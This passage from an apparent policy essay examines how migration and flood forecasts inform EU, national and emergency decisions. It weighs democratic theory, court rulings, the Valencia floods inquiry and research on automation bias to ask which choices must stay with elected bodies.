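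The forecast therefore had little visible effect on the size of either pool, and none on which states could use the first. The minimum that legislators wrote into the regulation in 2024 mattered far more. Bargaining determined how the Council adjusted that minimum for 2026, which states were excused and what counted as help. These choices cut the help that Spain recognised as real to 16% of the original €600 million, a much larger change than any plausible revision of the forecast would have caused.

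There is a good case for leaving such decisions to bargaining. The ministers answer to voters at home, while the JRC's model has not yet been shown to predict a year's arrivals unless it is given the general level in advance. If the pool followed the model automatically, an error could burden 26 countries. But after the first deal, Grande-Marlaska complained that solidarity must not become haggling over figures, and EMN Belgium's *EU Ministers agree on the solidarity pool for 2026* mentions doubts about whether a system that depends on yearly negotiations can last. Ministers should at least say which part of the figure comes from evidence and which part is a compromise. The adopted decision describes the needs as "based on" the Commission's analysis and projection, which makes the negotiated number look more like a calculated one.

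### The case for secrecy and the case against it

The Commission classified the detailed projection for 2026 as "RESTREINT UE/EU RESTRICTED", the lowest of the EU's four classification levels, used for information whose release could disadvantage the EU or a member state. It also withheld two documents with detailed statistics, saying their release could hamper the work of EU agencies. The proposals for the pool stay unpublished until the Council has acted. The Commission says the regulation requires this, though El Español reports that the Commission's aim in 2026 was to avoid divisions between governments.

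Secrecy has some advantages. If smugglers knew which stretch of coast the authorities expected to be quiet, they could send boats there. A detailed forecast may also contain frank judgments about whether the government of Libya or Turkey will keep its promises, and officials might leave these out if they had to publish it. In the negotiations, a government can raise a private pledge of 3,000 relocations more easily than it can go back on a public promise to its voters to accept nobody.

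These arguments justify less secrecy than the Commission practises. A smuggler learns little from a forecast of 50,000 to 70,000 crossings on a route over a year. Frontex already publishes past totals for each route, and the Commission announces whether it expects each to rise or fall. Only finer details, such as places, weeks and planned patrols, would be useful to smugglers. The Commission could remove those, along with its comments on foreign governments, and publish the rest.

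Secrecy is no longer needed to protect negotiations once they end. Even during the negotiations, reporters knew the size of both proposals before the Council formally adopted either pool. The rules also seem to be loosening in practice. After the political agreement of December 2025, each country's pledge stayed confidential, according to Agence Europe's *Solidarity Pool*. A year later, reporters could quote Germany's pledge from an official table on the day of that year's agreement.

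Secrecy does the most harm to the quality of the forecasts. The Commission is responsible for both the projection and much of the policy it credits with reducing arrivals, so it has an interest in forecasts that show its policy working. Without the ranges and the experts' assumptions, nobody outside the Commission can tell whether it accurately foresaw the drop in arrivals in 2026, overestimated it or merely extended the trend. Members of the European Parliament cannot make up for this by questioning the result, because the public report contains no projected figure to compare with actual arrivals.

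The Commission should publish the expected range for each route, with its main assumptions, on the day the Council adopts the pool. If the Commission fears that even this would help smugglers, it could wait until the year is over. By early 2027, a forecast for 2026 will be useless to smugglers, but researchers could still use it to test the method.

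## Which decisions must stay with elected bodies

If migration projections become more accurate, someone will suggest that EU ministers stop bargaining over the solidarity pool and let a model set the figure. The usual objection, that nobody elected the model, needs a fuller argument, because pensions already rise with an inflation index that is also unelected.

### The democratic argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

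1. Laws settle conflicts of interest and value among people of equal standing.
2. The people a law binds should therefore have an equal say in it and be able to remove those who made it.
3. Voters can neither elect a model nor remove it.
4. A model may therefore inform the choice of a law but not make it.

A more accurate forecast would not remove conflicts over how to respond to it. A judo club and a group of refugee volunteers may accept the same forecast of arrivals and still disagree about whether to turn the town's sports hall into a hostel.

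In *A militant defence of democracy*, the philosopher Cristina Lafont (2020) explains why both groups deserve a say. The state will force them to obey the law, so they have a right to see themselves as its authors, whether or not they know anything useful. Her *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020) argues that a political majority owes its opponents reasons, however wrong it thinks they are, because it is about to coerce them. Scientists, by contrast, can ignore a colleague whose view has long been disproved.

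Being able to elect a parliament that switches a model off may not be enough to keep voters in control. Lafont rejects a similar argument, that citizens stay in control if they freely chose to defer and can change their minds. She argues that, by that standard, people who appointed a dictator would be living in a democracy as long as they could withdraw their consent later.

Her own test is whether deference is "blind", and she distinguishes three senses of the word:

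| Kind of blind deference | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | Knowledge of the subject | A councillor who knows no hydrology relies on experts for the chance of a flood |
| Reflective | Any reason for choosing this adviser | The council buys the first flood model that a salesman offers |
| Political | Any reason to expect decisions that fit one's own values | The council lets the model choose which district to protect, without telling it what matters |

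Lafont objects mainly to political blindness. Citizens can rely on experts they don't understand if they have reason to think the decisions will serve their own interests and aims.

Suppose an AI model could accurately predict what citizens would decide if they had time to study a question. This would create a difficulty for the test, because citizens who deferred to the model would have reason to expect decisions that fit their values, and so their deference would not be politically blind. Lafont could reply that people make a decision their own only by checking it against their other beliefs, which nobody can do for them. The model would be predicting the result of a debate that never took place, which is a good reason not to let it replace the debate. Legislators could still use it to find objections they had overlooked.

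John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) argues that legitimate public decisions must allow people to participate and to understand what is going on, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. "Algocracy" is his word for a system in which algorithms shape and limit how people take part in decisions. He gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns goods to any free space, so workers need the software to find anything. For public decisions, Danaher thinks people need to know more than a system's general purpose. If software selects people for tax audits, citizens should be able to examine the factors it uses.

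Danaher does not want to scrap such systems, because they can find tax evaders an understaffed agency would miss, and careful design might make them less biased than officials. But he doubts that human review solves the problem, because citizens and judges would depend on a few specialists to explain the software.

Demanding an explanation is too strict for some forecasts. Nobody can fully explain how Google DeepMind's model predicts a hurricane's strength correctly, but anyone can compare its forecasts with what the storm did. For a factual question, a public record of the model's accuracy is a fair substitute for an explanation. But that record can't prove that a model chose the right district to protect, so residents of the district it didn't choose are entitled to reasons.

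The democratic argument is also incomplete for migration, because asylum law binds people who have no vote in the country that applies it. Leaving the decision to parliament gives residents an equal say, but not asylum seekers at the border. Lafont defends effective rights to challenge laws in court, partly because consolidated majorities may not listen to minorities. Asylum seekers need these rights even more because they cannot vote.

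### Rule by the knowledgeable

Jason Brennan rejects giving everyone an equal say. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), he points out that voters exercise power over other people as well as themselves. He compares a careless electorate to a jury that convicts someone without listening to the evidence. It would be wrong to enforce that verdict even if the defendant was guilty, and even if the same jury had judged every other case well. Under Brennan's "competence principle", it is likewise unjust for governments to change people's lives by force through incompetent decisions. He would restrict voting to people with enough political knowledge, for example by setting an exam. Philosophers call rule by the knowledgeable "epistocracy".

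Brennan's argument has some force against a government that ignores forecasts. An exam tests political judgment only indirectly, whereas forecasters are scored on their predictions, and the best AI bots now score as well as professionals. If a minister orders 4,000 beds on a hunch, despite a well-tested forecast that 8,000 people will need one, those who end up sleeping outside can make the same complaint as Brennan's defendant.

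David Estlund replies that knowledge does not confer authority. A nutritionist may know what someone should eat but has no right to force them to eat it. Brennan answers that he is only arguing against putting incompetent people in charge, not for putting experts in charge. But then someone has to decide who is incompetent. In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), Estlund argues that any distribution of power needs a justification that all reasonable citizens could accept. He grants that a better-educated population would tend to rule more wisely, but argues that a reasonable person could still doubt that giving educated people extra votes would help, because they might share biases that cancel out the benefit of their education. Brennan accepts Estlund's requirement and concedes that a voting exam may violate it, but argues that universal suffrage is worse.

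A model can be biased despite its accuracy, just as Estlund argues that educated voters may be biased despite their knowledge. A model trained on border guards' detections might be the most accurate available and still miss people on routes with few patrols. Citizens could reasonably object to being governed by it without disputing its average accuracy.

Experts can disagree, or be trustworthy on different subjects. Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* argues that citizens who have reason to obey an expert often have reason to obey different experts, so no single expert gains general authority. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that we don't have to choose between democracy and expertise, because a well-functioning representative democracy already produces a defensible form of rule by the knowledgeable.

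Brennan's principle is more convincing as a duty on those who hold power. A minister planning asylum places should have to consider the best forecast and explain any departure from it. This makes the decision more competent and leaves it with someone voters can remove.

### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson would leave the goals to voters and hand over everything else. In *Futarchy*, he proposes a form of government that would work as follows:

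1. Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, W. It could start from national income and include health, leisure, inequality and the environment.
2. When someone proposes a bill, traders bet on the future value of W in two markets. Bets in one count only if the bill passes, and bets in the other only if it fails.
3. The bill becomes law if the markets clearly estimate that W will be higher with it than without it:

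E(W | bill passes) > E(W | bill fails)

Officials later measure W, and the traders who were right make money.

Hanson favors markets because, he argues, governments often adopt harmful policies that well-informed people had warned against. Putting those people in charge would let them serve their own interests, while a market rewards anyone who corrects a mistake and drives out people who overrate their own knowledge. He cites betting markets that predicted US elections better than opinion polls did, and Hewlett-Packard's printer sales better than the company's own forecasts. AI bots could make such markets cheaper to run.

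Legislators have to decide in advance how the welfare measure W will resolve every conflict. Suppose a border bill would save €100 million but send 50 refugees back to danger. If W counts each return as a loss of €1 million, the bill becomes law. If W counts it as €3 million, the bill fails. Legislators may have fixed that number years earlier, in a technical annex, without imagining this bill. They could change it when the bill comes up, but then they would be back to debating bills one at a time. Those who think no saving can justify such a return would want to keep the bill out of the market.

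The prices can also be misleading, because traders can correctly forecast W both with and without a bill and still not know the bill's effect on W. If a bill to suspend asylum is more likely to pass when a war breaks out nearby, W will be lower on average in the futures where it passes, even if the bill itself does no harm.

Hanson's division works better for narrow goals. A council might decide to protect as many homes as possible from a flood and use a forecast to decide which streets to protect first. The council can leave the order to the forecast because it would be content with whichever order protects the most homes.

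### Central banks, agencies and AI

Legislatures already delegate decisions to officials whom voters cannot remove. Central bankers set interest rates that cause some families to lose their homes, and governments deliberately make the bankers hard to remove. The EU treaties set the European Central Bank's main goal, stable prices, and member states can change those treaties only unanimously. If this is acceptable, voters' inability to remove a model is not by itself a decisive objection to delegating to it.

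Lafont accepts that experts may set interest rates, as long as citizens have first democratically chosen the goals and priorities. She argues that in a pandemic, doctors and economists can describe the hard choices, but citizens have to decide which freedoms to limit and which economic risks to take.

Central banks meet this condition fairly well. Statisticians measure inflation every month, and a bank that raises rates too far can cut them again. Asylum policy has no agreed goal, since some voters want fewer arrivals and others want more refugees to find safety. An agency or model told to "manage migration" would have to choose between these goals.

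In November 2026, AI company leaders argued publicly about a much wider transfer of power to AI. The news site Axios had reported that some staff at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, thought humans would and should hand over authority to superintelligent AI. Anthropic disputed this portrayal, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also warned against losing human control.

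Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to claim that he wants humans to surrender free will to AI. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces his post, which says that the case against autocracy holds even if autocrats make better decisions, and that it applies "word for word" to government by AI. He distinguished this from letting AI do particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, an AFP report, notes that he spoke in February of wanting to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI.

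None of the three executives publicly defended a handover of government. Their disagreement leaves open which tasks count as governing. An evacuation order, for example, is both life-critical and an exercise of state power.

### What the law allows legislatures to delegate

Courts have long ruled on the limits of what a legislature may hand over to ministers and agencies, and those limits still apply when a minister or agency relies on a model.

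Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a law to give the Commission power to supplement or amend the law's "non-essential elements". The law must define the aims, content, scope and duration of that power, and the essential elements must stay in the law itself. The yearly decisions on the solidarity pool fall under a different provision, which covers implementing decisions, but the EU's top court requires essential elements to stay in the law there too.

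The leading case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Parliament v Council of the European Union* (2012), concerns patrols at sea. In 2010 the Council adopted rules for operations coordinated by Frontex, using a power to supplement the Schengen Borders Code, the EU's law on border control. According to the judgment, guards could board and search a boat, apprehend the people on it, order it to change course or hand the people over to a country outside the EU.

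The EU Court of Justice annulled the Frontex sea borders rules because it considered them a "major development" of the Schengen Borders Code that needed the European Parliament's approval (Migrants at Sea, *EU Court of Justice Annuls Frontex Sea Borders Rule*, 2012). The court reasoned that deciding what border guards may do to people requires political choices between conflicting interests, and that such powers can interfere seriously with fundamental rights. It left the rules in force until legislators replaced them in 2014.

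The code left room for forecasts by requiring border authorities to adapt the number of guards and their methods to "existing or foreseen risks and threats". A forecast could therefore help decide how many boats patrol a stretch of sea, but not what powers the crews have over the people they find.

A forecast also helped the 2010 rules to pass. The Parliament could have blocked them. According to an account quoted by Statewatch, a civil liberties group, many members thought the rules exceeded the Council's powers but let them through because they expected more migration by sea that summer and preferred an imperfect rule to none. The Council later argued that the Parliament had lost its right to sue by not objecting. The court disagreed, so the Parliament's failure to object did not make the rules lawful.

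Germany's Federal Constitutional Court similarly holds that parliament itself must decide the matters essential to basic rights. In 1972 it ruled that universities could turn applicants away when courses were full, but that the legislature had to set the main criteria for choosing among them. In 1978, in a case about a nuclear reactor at Kalkar, the court held that only parliament could decide whether to allow this use of nuclear power. But parliament could require protection that matched the current state of science and technology, without listing every technical standard. By similar reasoning, a German law could probably refer to the best available flood model if parliament had decided what the forecast would be used for.

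The doctrine doesn't rule out automatic restrictions. In April 2021 the German parliament imposed night curfews and limits on private meetings in any district where the seven-day total of new Covid-19 infections exceeded 100 per 100,000 people for three days in a row. The court upheld both measures that November. Parliament had chosen the threshold, the restrictions and an end date, and the rule relied on recorded infections rather than forecasts.

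American law is much more permissive. Congress may not give away its legislative power, but it may leave decisions to an agency if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has struck down laws for breaking this rule only twice, both times in 1935, according to the *Harvard Law Review*'s *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

That case happened to involve a forecast. Telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet services. Every quarter, a private company projects how much the fund will need. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) then calculates the rate that companies must pay:

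rate = projected costs of the fund / projected revenue of the companies

Under the FCC's rules, the projections and the rate count as approved if the commission does not act within 14 days. A federal appeals court called the charge a "misbegotten tax", SCOTUSblog reports, and objected to the combination of Congress's vague instructions to the FCC and the private company's role. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 6–3 in June 2025, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC's Universal Service Fund* (2025). The Court found that Congress had given enough guidance and that the FCC kept the final say over the company.

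The ruling suggests that Congress could let an agency charge fees based on an AI forecast. A separate rule, the "major questions" doctrine, requires clear permission from Congress before an agency makes decisions of vast economic and political importance. But American courts would probably not object to an agency that approved forecasts by staying silent, even if nobody there had checked them, though this would not settle whether officials really control such decisions.

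### Three tests for drawing the line

The philosophical arguments and the court cases suggest three tests. Does the decision rank competing interests? Does it restrict rights? Can anyone reverse it?

| Decision | Ranks interests? | Restricts rights? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocating sandbags | Yes, between streets | No | Until the water arrives |
| Ordering an evacuation | Yes, safety against liberty and income | Yes, usually for days | Mostly, since people can go home |
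| Capping asylum places | Yes, between newcomers and other uses of money | Only if it also limits the right to asylum | The cap is, but a wrongful refusal may not be |
| Suspending asylum claims | Yes, border control against protection | Yes, severely | Not for someone sent back to danger |
| Declaring an emergency early | Yes | Depends on the powers it releases | Formally, but its effects may last |

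All five decisions rank interests, so under this test alone, parliament would have to decide even where sandbags go. A more useful test is whether an elected body has already settled the ranking. Suppose there are enough sandbags for either ten villas worth €1 million each or 40 flats worth €150,000 each. A program will choose the villas if its goal is to protect the most property value, but the flats if its goal is to protect the most homes. The council should choose between those goals before the flood season. After that, a program can draw up the list and an official can send the trucks without another vote.

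The test of whether a decision restricts people's rights has the firmest basis in European law, but it does not cover large spending choices. A government may cancel a dyke to pay for migrant hostels, or cancel the hostels to pay for the dyke, without restricting anyone's rights. Voters still need to be able to hold someone responsible for that choice, which is why parliaments vote on budgets.

Whether a decision can be reversed is a better guide to the safeguards it needs than to who should make it. A town can cancel an evacuation, but people may drown if the order has to wait for a parliamentary debate. The legislature should therefore decide in advance who may order an evacuation, on what grounds, and whether the police may remove people who refuse to leave. A mayor can then act on a forecast within minutes and answer to voters afterwards.

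A government may limit how many refugees it brings in from abroad, as the US president does each year after consulting Congress. An elected body can set that limit, and can use forecasts of housing and need to do so. A cap on how many people may seek asylum at the border is different, because EU law gives each of them the right to apply. Officials can use forecasts to plan how many beds to prepare, but not to determine how many people have a right to protection. In January 2016, Austria's government announced a limit of 37,500 asylum seekers for the year. Two law professors it had asked for advice, Bernd-Christian Funk and Walter Obwexer, concluded that the government could not refuse to examine claims above that number.

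Suspending asylum claims requires a vote in parliament, but that vote may not be enough. In July 2024 Finland's parliament voted 167 to 31 to let the government stop accepting asylum applications on part of the border for up to a month at a time. The government must have at least a justified suspicion that another state is using migrants to put pressure on Finland. The law needed a five-sixths majority because it departed from the constitution. The vote gives it far more democratic authority than a model or a minister could, but Finland is still bound by EU law. In 2022 the EU's top court ruled against a Lithuanian law that in effect kept people who had crossed irregularly from applying for asylum during an emergency over mass arrivals, and a forecast of record arrivals would not have changed that ruling.

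### Declaring an emergency before the event

Emergency laws often let governments act on a prediction, but they differ in what they require and how soon they give legislators a say.

| Law | Ground for acting early | Role of the legislature |
|---|---|---|
| UK Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | An emergency is "about to occur" | Emergency regulations lapse unless both Houses approve them within seven days of receiving them |
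| US Stafford Act | Federal help is needed to "lessen or avert the threat of a catastrophe" | None in the declaration, though Congress votes the money |
| French law of 1955 on the state of emergency | "Imminent danger" from serious breaches of public order | Only a new law can extend it beyond 12 days |
| Article 115a of Germany's Basic Law | An armed attack is imminent | The Bundestag normally decides by a two-thirds majority, with the consent of the Bundesrat, which represents the states |

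The American law is the easiest to justify, because an early declaration mainly releases money and federal help. President George W. Bush declared an emergency in Louisiana on 27 August 2005, two days before Hurricane Katrina came ashore. A false alarm would have wasted supplies. The British act allows much more, including regulations that confiscate property, ban travel and order people to leave an area, so it makes sense that Parliament has to approve them within days. Ministers must also be satisfied that the measures are necessary, urgent and proportionate.

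None of these laws sets a minimum probability or a maximum lead time. In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), a case on the detention of foreign terrorism suspects, the European Court of Human Rights held that a state need not wait for disaster to strike before it acts. The court accepted the British government's judgment that the country faced an emergency, but ruled that detaining only foreigners was disproportionate. Even a credible prediction therefore does not justify every measure a government takes in response.

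A river forecast that gives a 60% chance of a severe flood in three days fits the words "about to occur" reasonably well, but a migration projection for the next calendar year does not. The EU's crisis rules for asylum, Regulation 2024/1359, are stricter. Mass arrivals must be large enough to stop a well-prepared country's asylum, reception or return system from functioning, and a forecast that this might happen is not enough. Even then, the Council must authorise any exceptions, which include more time to register claims but not a right to refuse them.

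A legislature that lets ministers declare an emergency before a predicted event should require them to publish the forecast, its probability and the expected date. An emergency over a flood due on Thursday can then lapse on Saturday if the river has stayed low. An emergency over expected migrant arrivals is harder to end, because if few people come, ministers can say their own measures were the reason. The law should therefore require an end date when the emergency is declared, and ministers who want to extend it should have to present an updated forecast and win a new vote.

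## How officials and politicians use forecasts in practice

Emergency and migration laws usually leave the final decision to a person. For example, a mayor orders an evacuation, and ministers set the size of the solidarity pool. This protects voters only if that person considers the forecast and then makes up their own mind. In practice, officials sometimes ignore a forecast, accept it without checking, or cite it to support a choice they had already made.

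### The Valencia floods of October 2024

On 29 October 2024, floods killed about 230 people in the Valencia region of eastern Spain. Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, the judge investigating the disaster, wrote that forecasters had announced the storm days ahead and predicted that it would peak on the 29th (Ballester, 2026, *La jueza de la dana pide al TSJCV que investigue a Mazón*). AEMET, the state weather agency, issued a red warning, its highest level, more than 12 hours before the regional government sent an alert to people's phones.

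Spain's regional governments run civil protection. Valencia's president was Carlos Mazón, and the regional minister for emergencies was Salomé Pradas. The timeline below combines Ara's *This was the minute-by-minute report of the DANA day* (2025), court testimony reported in Ara's *Salomé Pradas and the Fire Chief stopped the ES-Alert dispatch*, and a log by Spain's environment ministry, MITECO (2024). The ministry is a party to the dispute because it oversees AEMET and the river authority that measured the water.

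| Time | Warnings and measurements | Regional government |
|---|---|---|
| 07:36 | AEMET issues a red warning for part of Valencia province | Ministers keep to their normal schedules |
| 09:43 | AEMET extends the warning to the northern coast and interior | |
| 12:07 | The river authority reports 264 cubic metres per second in the Poyo ravine, and rising | |
| 13:45 | | Mazón calls a university's decision to cancel classes "excessive" |
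| 14:53 | | Pradas accepts help from a military emergency unit, which the national government had offered at 12:23 |
| 16:13 | The flow in the ravine is down to 28.7 and falling | |
| 16:23 | AEMET tells the region of a slow storm near the city, with over 100 mm of rain in an hour | |
| 17:00 | | The emergency committee meets |
| 17:10–17:38 | | A senior official twice proposes a phone alert |
| 18:00 | The ravine is overflowing | The committee is worried about the Forata dam, on another river |
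| 18:36 | | The committee decides to send an alert |
| 18:43 | The river authority reports 1,686 cubic metres per second in the ravine | |
| 20:11 | | The alert tells people to avoid travelling |
| 20:57 | | A second alert tells them to stay at home and on high ground |

In the morning, regional leaders largely ignored the forecast. At 11:47 Mazón played down the rain in a video he later deleted, as El Periódico's *El paso atrás que salvó a Carlos Mazón de ser investigado* (2026) recounts. He spent most of the afternoon at lunch.

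The afternoon is harder to judge. Flooding from the Poyo ravine caused most of the deaths, and the measured flow there fell for hours before rising almost sixtyfold in under three hours. The river authority sent no email about that flow between 16:13 and 18:43, although the readings were public online. It did email repeated heavy-rain alerts from 16:26, when the gauge at Chiva passed a threshold of 30 mm in an hour, but somebody still had to work out how that rain would affect the flow in the ravine. A forecast of the flow would have been more useful to the committee than either the red warning, which covered a large area, or the latest flow reading.

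Staff were also overwhelmed. The emergency centre had less than half its planned workforce, and Ara reports that it received 2,438 calls between 17:00 and 18:00. Technicians did not tell their superiors that the ravine was overflowing. They said they had no authority to interrupt the committee, and five people from the river authority were already attending by video.

Writing the alert took longer than deciding to send it. Jorge Suárez, the official who had proposed it, testified that he had a draft by 17:45. Rallo (2025), in *Key Official in Dana Management on Pradas*, attributes the delay to doubts about the wording, a video call with mayors, and changes to words and accents in the Spanish and Valencian versions. But Suárez's alert was for towns threatened by the dam, so people along the ravine would not have received it even if the committee had sent it at 17:45.

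No rule linked AEMET's red warning to a phone alert. The 30 mm rain threshold only triggered an email. An alert costs little to send, so the cost-loss rule favours sending one even when the chance of disaster is fairly low, though too many false alarms might teach people to ignore alerts. The region acted faster on 28 September 2025, when it sent an alert shortly after AEMET declared a red warning and before the storm arrived, according to Ara's *The DANA judge wants to compare the last ES-Alert shipment*.

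### What the Valencia inquiries found

*La jueza de la dana* (La Marea, 2025) reports that in February 2025 Ruiz Tobarra described the 20:11 alert as "notably late" and wrong in its content. She concluded that nobody could have prevented the damage to property, but that the deaths were avoidable. Most victims died before the alert, according to the judicial investigation (Orain, 2025). Many people died in their homes and garages. Ruiz Tobarra has also criticised the advice to stay at home, and *La jueza de la dana dice que faltaron "alertas y comunicaciones precisas"* (Marco, 2026) reports that in November 2026 she called it a mistake for people on ground floors and in garages.

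Pradas had said the alert was a matter for technicians. *La causa de la dana estrecha el cerco sobre Mazón* (Ballester, 2026) describes video from the emergency centre, which investigators obtained only after ten months, in which she gives instructions about the alert's text and asks to see the next message before it goes out. Political leaders were therefore making decisions they later attributed to experts.

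In February 2026 the judge asked the region's high court to open a criminal investigation of Mazón, but it refused in March and confirmed its decision in April. Since 2020, Valencian law has let the president take command by declaring a catastrophic emergency. Mazón never did, so command stayed with Pradas. *El TSJCV confirma su decisión de no investigar a Mazón* (Plaza, 2026) quotes the court's reasoning that a leader's discretionary choice does not become a crime just because another option would have worked better. The judges also required proof that acting would have prevented the deaths.

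Mazón, who resigned as president in November 2025, told Ruiz Tobarra in September 2026 that he had not held back the alert and had no direct responsibility for the emergency, according to *Mazón vuelve a lavarse las manos con la DANA* (Barrionuevo, 2026). The case against Pradas and her deputy, Emilio Argüeso, continues. *La macrocausa por la DANA en Valencia alcanza 71 tomos* (Pellicer Terol, 2026) reports that the case included 690 statements by late October and that several lawyers doubted it could close before April 2027.

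The high court had sound reasons not to treat poor management as automatically criminal. But its ruling means that a president who stays out of an emergency may face less legal risk than one who takes command and makes a mistake. Voters may not correct this incentive. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

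### The warnings before 2015

The signs that more refugees would come to Europe in 2015 were less specific than AEMET's warning. Detected irregular crossings into the EU had risen from about 107,000 in 2013 to 283,000 in 2014. In December 2014 the World Food Programme ran out of money and briefly suspended food vouchers for 1.7 million Syrian refugees in neighbouring countries. Angenendt and colleagues argue that governments had enough data but gave it too little attention.

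The official forecasts were also wrong, which is part of the explanation. In February 2015 the German authorities expected 300,000 asylum applications that year. They raised the figure to 450,000 in May and 800,000 in August. About 890,000 asylum seekers arrived, so a minister who had followed the February forecast would have prepared for about a third of them.

Politicians therefore overlooked an early warning, not an accurate forecast. The warning also looks clearer in hindsight. To judge how much attention it deserved, researchers would have to count the years in which similar signs appeared and few people came.

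Even a clear signal may not reach a minister in time. Angenendt and colleagues found that ministries often have too few staff to digest forecasts and no set procedure for using them in decisions. Ministers also prefer simple facts to wide ranges with probabilities attached, which are harder to act on. In Valencia, by contrast, Spain's weather agency, AEMET, had a familiar colour scale and a direct telephone line to the emergency office.

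### Accepting a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Those without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of events, while those with an aid responded correctly to 59% of the events it failed to point out.

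Research on public decisions has produced more mixed results. In 2023 Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

| Participants | Did they follow the algorithm more than the expert? | Did they follow advice more when it fitted a stereotype? |
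|---|---|---|
| 605 people | No | Not tested |
| 904 people | No | Yes |
| 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

In the second experiment, people were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. Human review may therefore fail to remove discrimination, because reviewers may correct only the errors that surprise them.

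The civil servants did not show this pattern, and the researchers suggest that a recent scandal had made them more careful. The Dutch tax authority, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents, many from immigrant families, of childcare benefit fraud. The experiments compared trust in an algorithm with trust in an expert, so they would not detect people who trust both too much.

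*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), by researchers at the Joint Research Centre, tested 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their review did not prevent the discrimination.

Evidence from real decisions also varies. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the result, but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. By contrast, the front-line officials Snow interviewed for *From satisficing to artificing* most often combined their tool's advice with their own judgment. Some ignored the tool, and few simply deferred to it. Interviews are weaker evidence on this point than records of decisions, because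 officials may not notice that they are deferring or may not want to admit it.

In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge received an algorithm's assessment of the defendant in some cases and not in others. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025) and found that the algorithm's recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions on cash bail.

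Advice can also change a decision without anyone deferring to it. Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2021) asked 2,140 members of the public to make simulated decisions about bail and government home-improvement loans. Seeing a computer's risk estimates made participants' own estimates more accurate, but it also made them more cautious about lending, which reduced government aid by 8.3%. The algorithm had estimated only how likely borrowers were to default, yet participants changed how much risk they would accept. If ministers react the same way to a forecast of arrivals, it could shift their action threshold even though it includes no advice on where to set it.

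### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to supervise such systems. Chapters of law and guidance on both sides of the Atlantic assume that an official can catch a machine's mistakes. Green argues against this assumption as follows:

1. People are poor at telling when an algorithm is wrong, and they often make its results worse when they override it.
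2. A requirement for human oversight therefore gives little protection.
3. But the requirement makes flawed systems look safe, so governments can adopt them more easily.
4. When something goes wrong, agencies and developers can blame the official who was supposed to notice.

Green would instead put the burden on institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show by experiment that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a democratic say on whether to approve it.

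The best evidence against his first premise comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. A computer fault gave them some incorrect risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, though nobody had told them about the fault. They had other information about the families, which let them notice that something was wrong.

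This suggests that oversight works better when officials have independent evidence and time to use it. It also supports Green's proposal, since an agency could test by experiment whether its own staff meet those conditions. A person who rarely improves an average decision may still be worth keeping to stop one based on an absurd forecast, such as 50 million arrivals because of a misplaced decimal point. In that case, the agency should claim only that its staff can catch gross errors.

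A minister with a yearly migration forecast is less able to spot an error than the staff in Allegheny County. She has no case files to check the forecast against and cannot tell from experience whether 50,000 arrivals should have been 70,000. But she has months to decide and can ask for a second forecast. How well she can oversee the forecast depends mostly on whether her advisers know enough to question its assumptions.

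### Using a forecast to justify a decision

A forecast can also serve as an argument. Angenendt and colleagues held background conversations with 26 representatives of German ministries and agencies, EU bodies, research consortiums and NGOs, all of whom helped to plan, produce or use migration predictions. The researchers wanted to know why governments kept investing in tools of limited practical use. They found several political reasons:

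- **Communication.** Paying for forecasts suggests that the government has control over a field full of shocks. Simple charts help to get a message across, but often leave out the uncertainty.
- **Legitimation.** Officials use figures to support decisions that they have already made.
- **Funding.** Frontex uses trends in irregular migration to win support for its own expansion. The Danish Refugee Council and Save the Children openly name fundraising as one reason for their models.
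- **Rivalry.** Ministries treat exclusive knowledge as an advantage over other ministries. Competition between departments of the European Commission may have delayed a common EU forecasting tool.

Some of these uses are harmless or even helpful. An aid organisation that raises money with a sound forecast can act before a crisis, when help is cheaper. A minister may cite a forecast to support a decision already made, and both the forecast and the decision may be right. But if officials publish only the forecasts that support their plans, they may mislead parliament even when every published figure is accurate.

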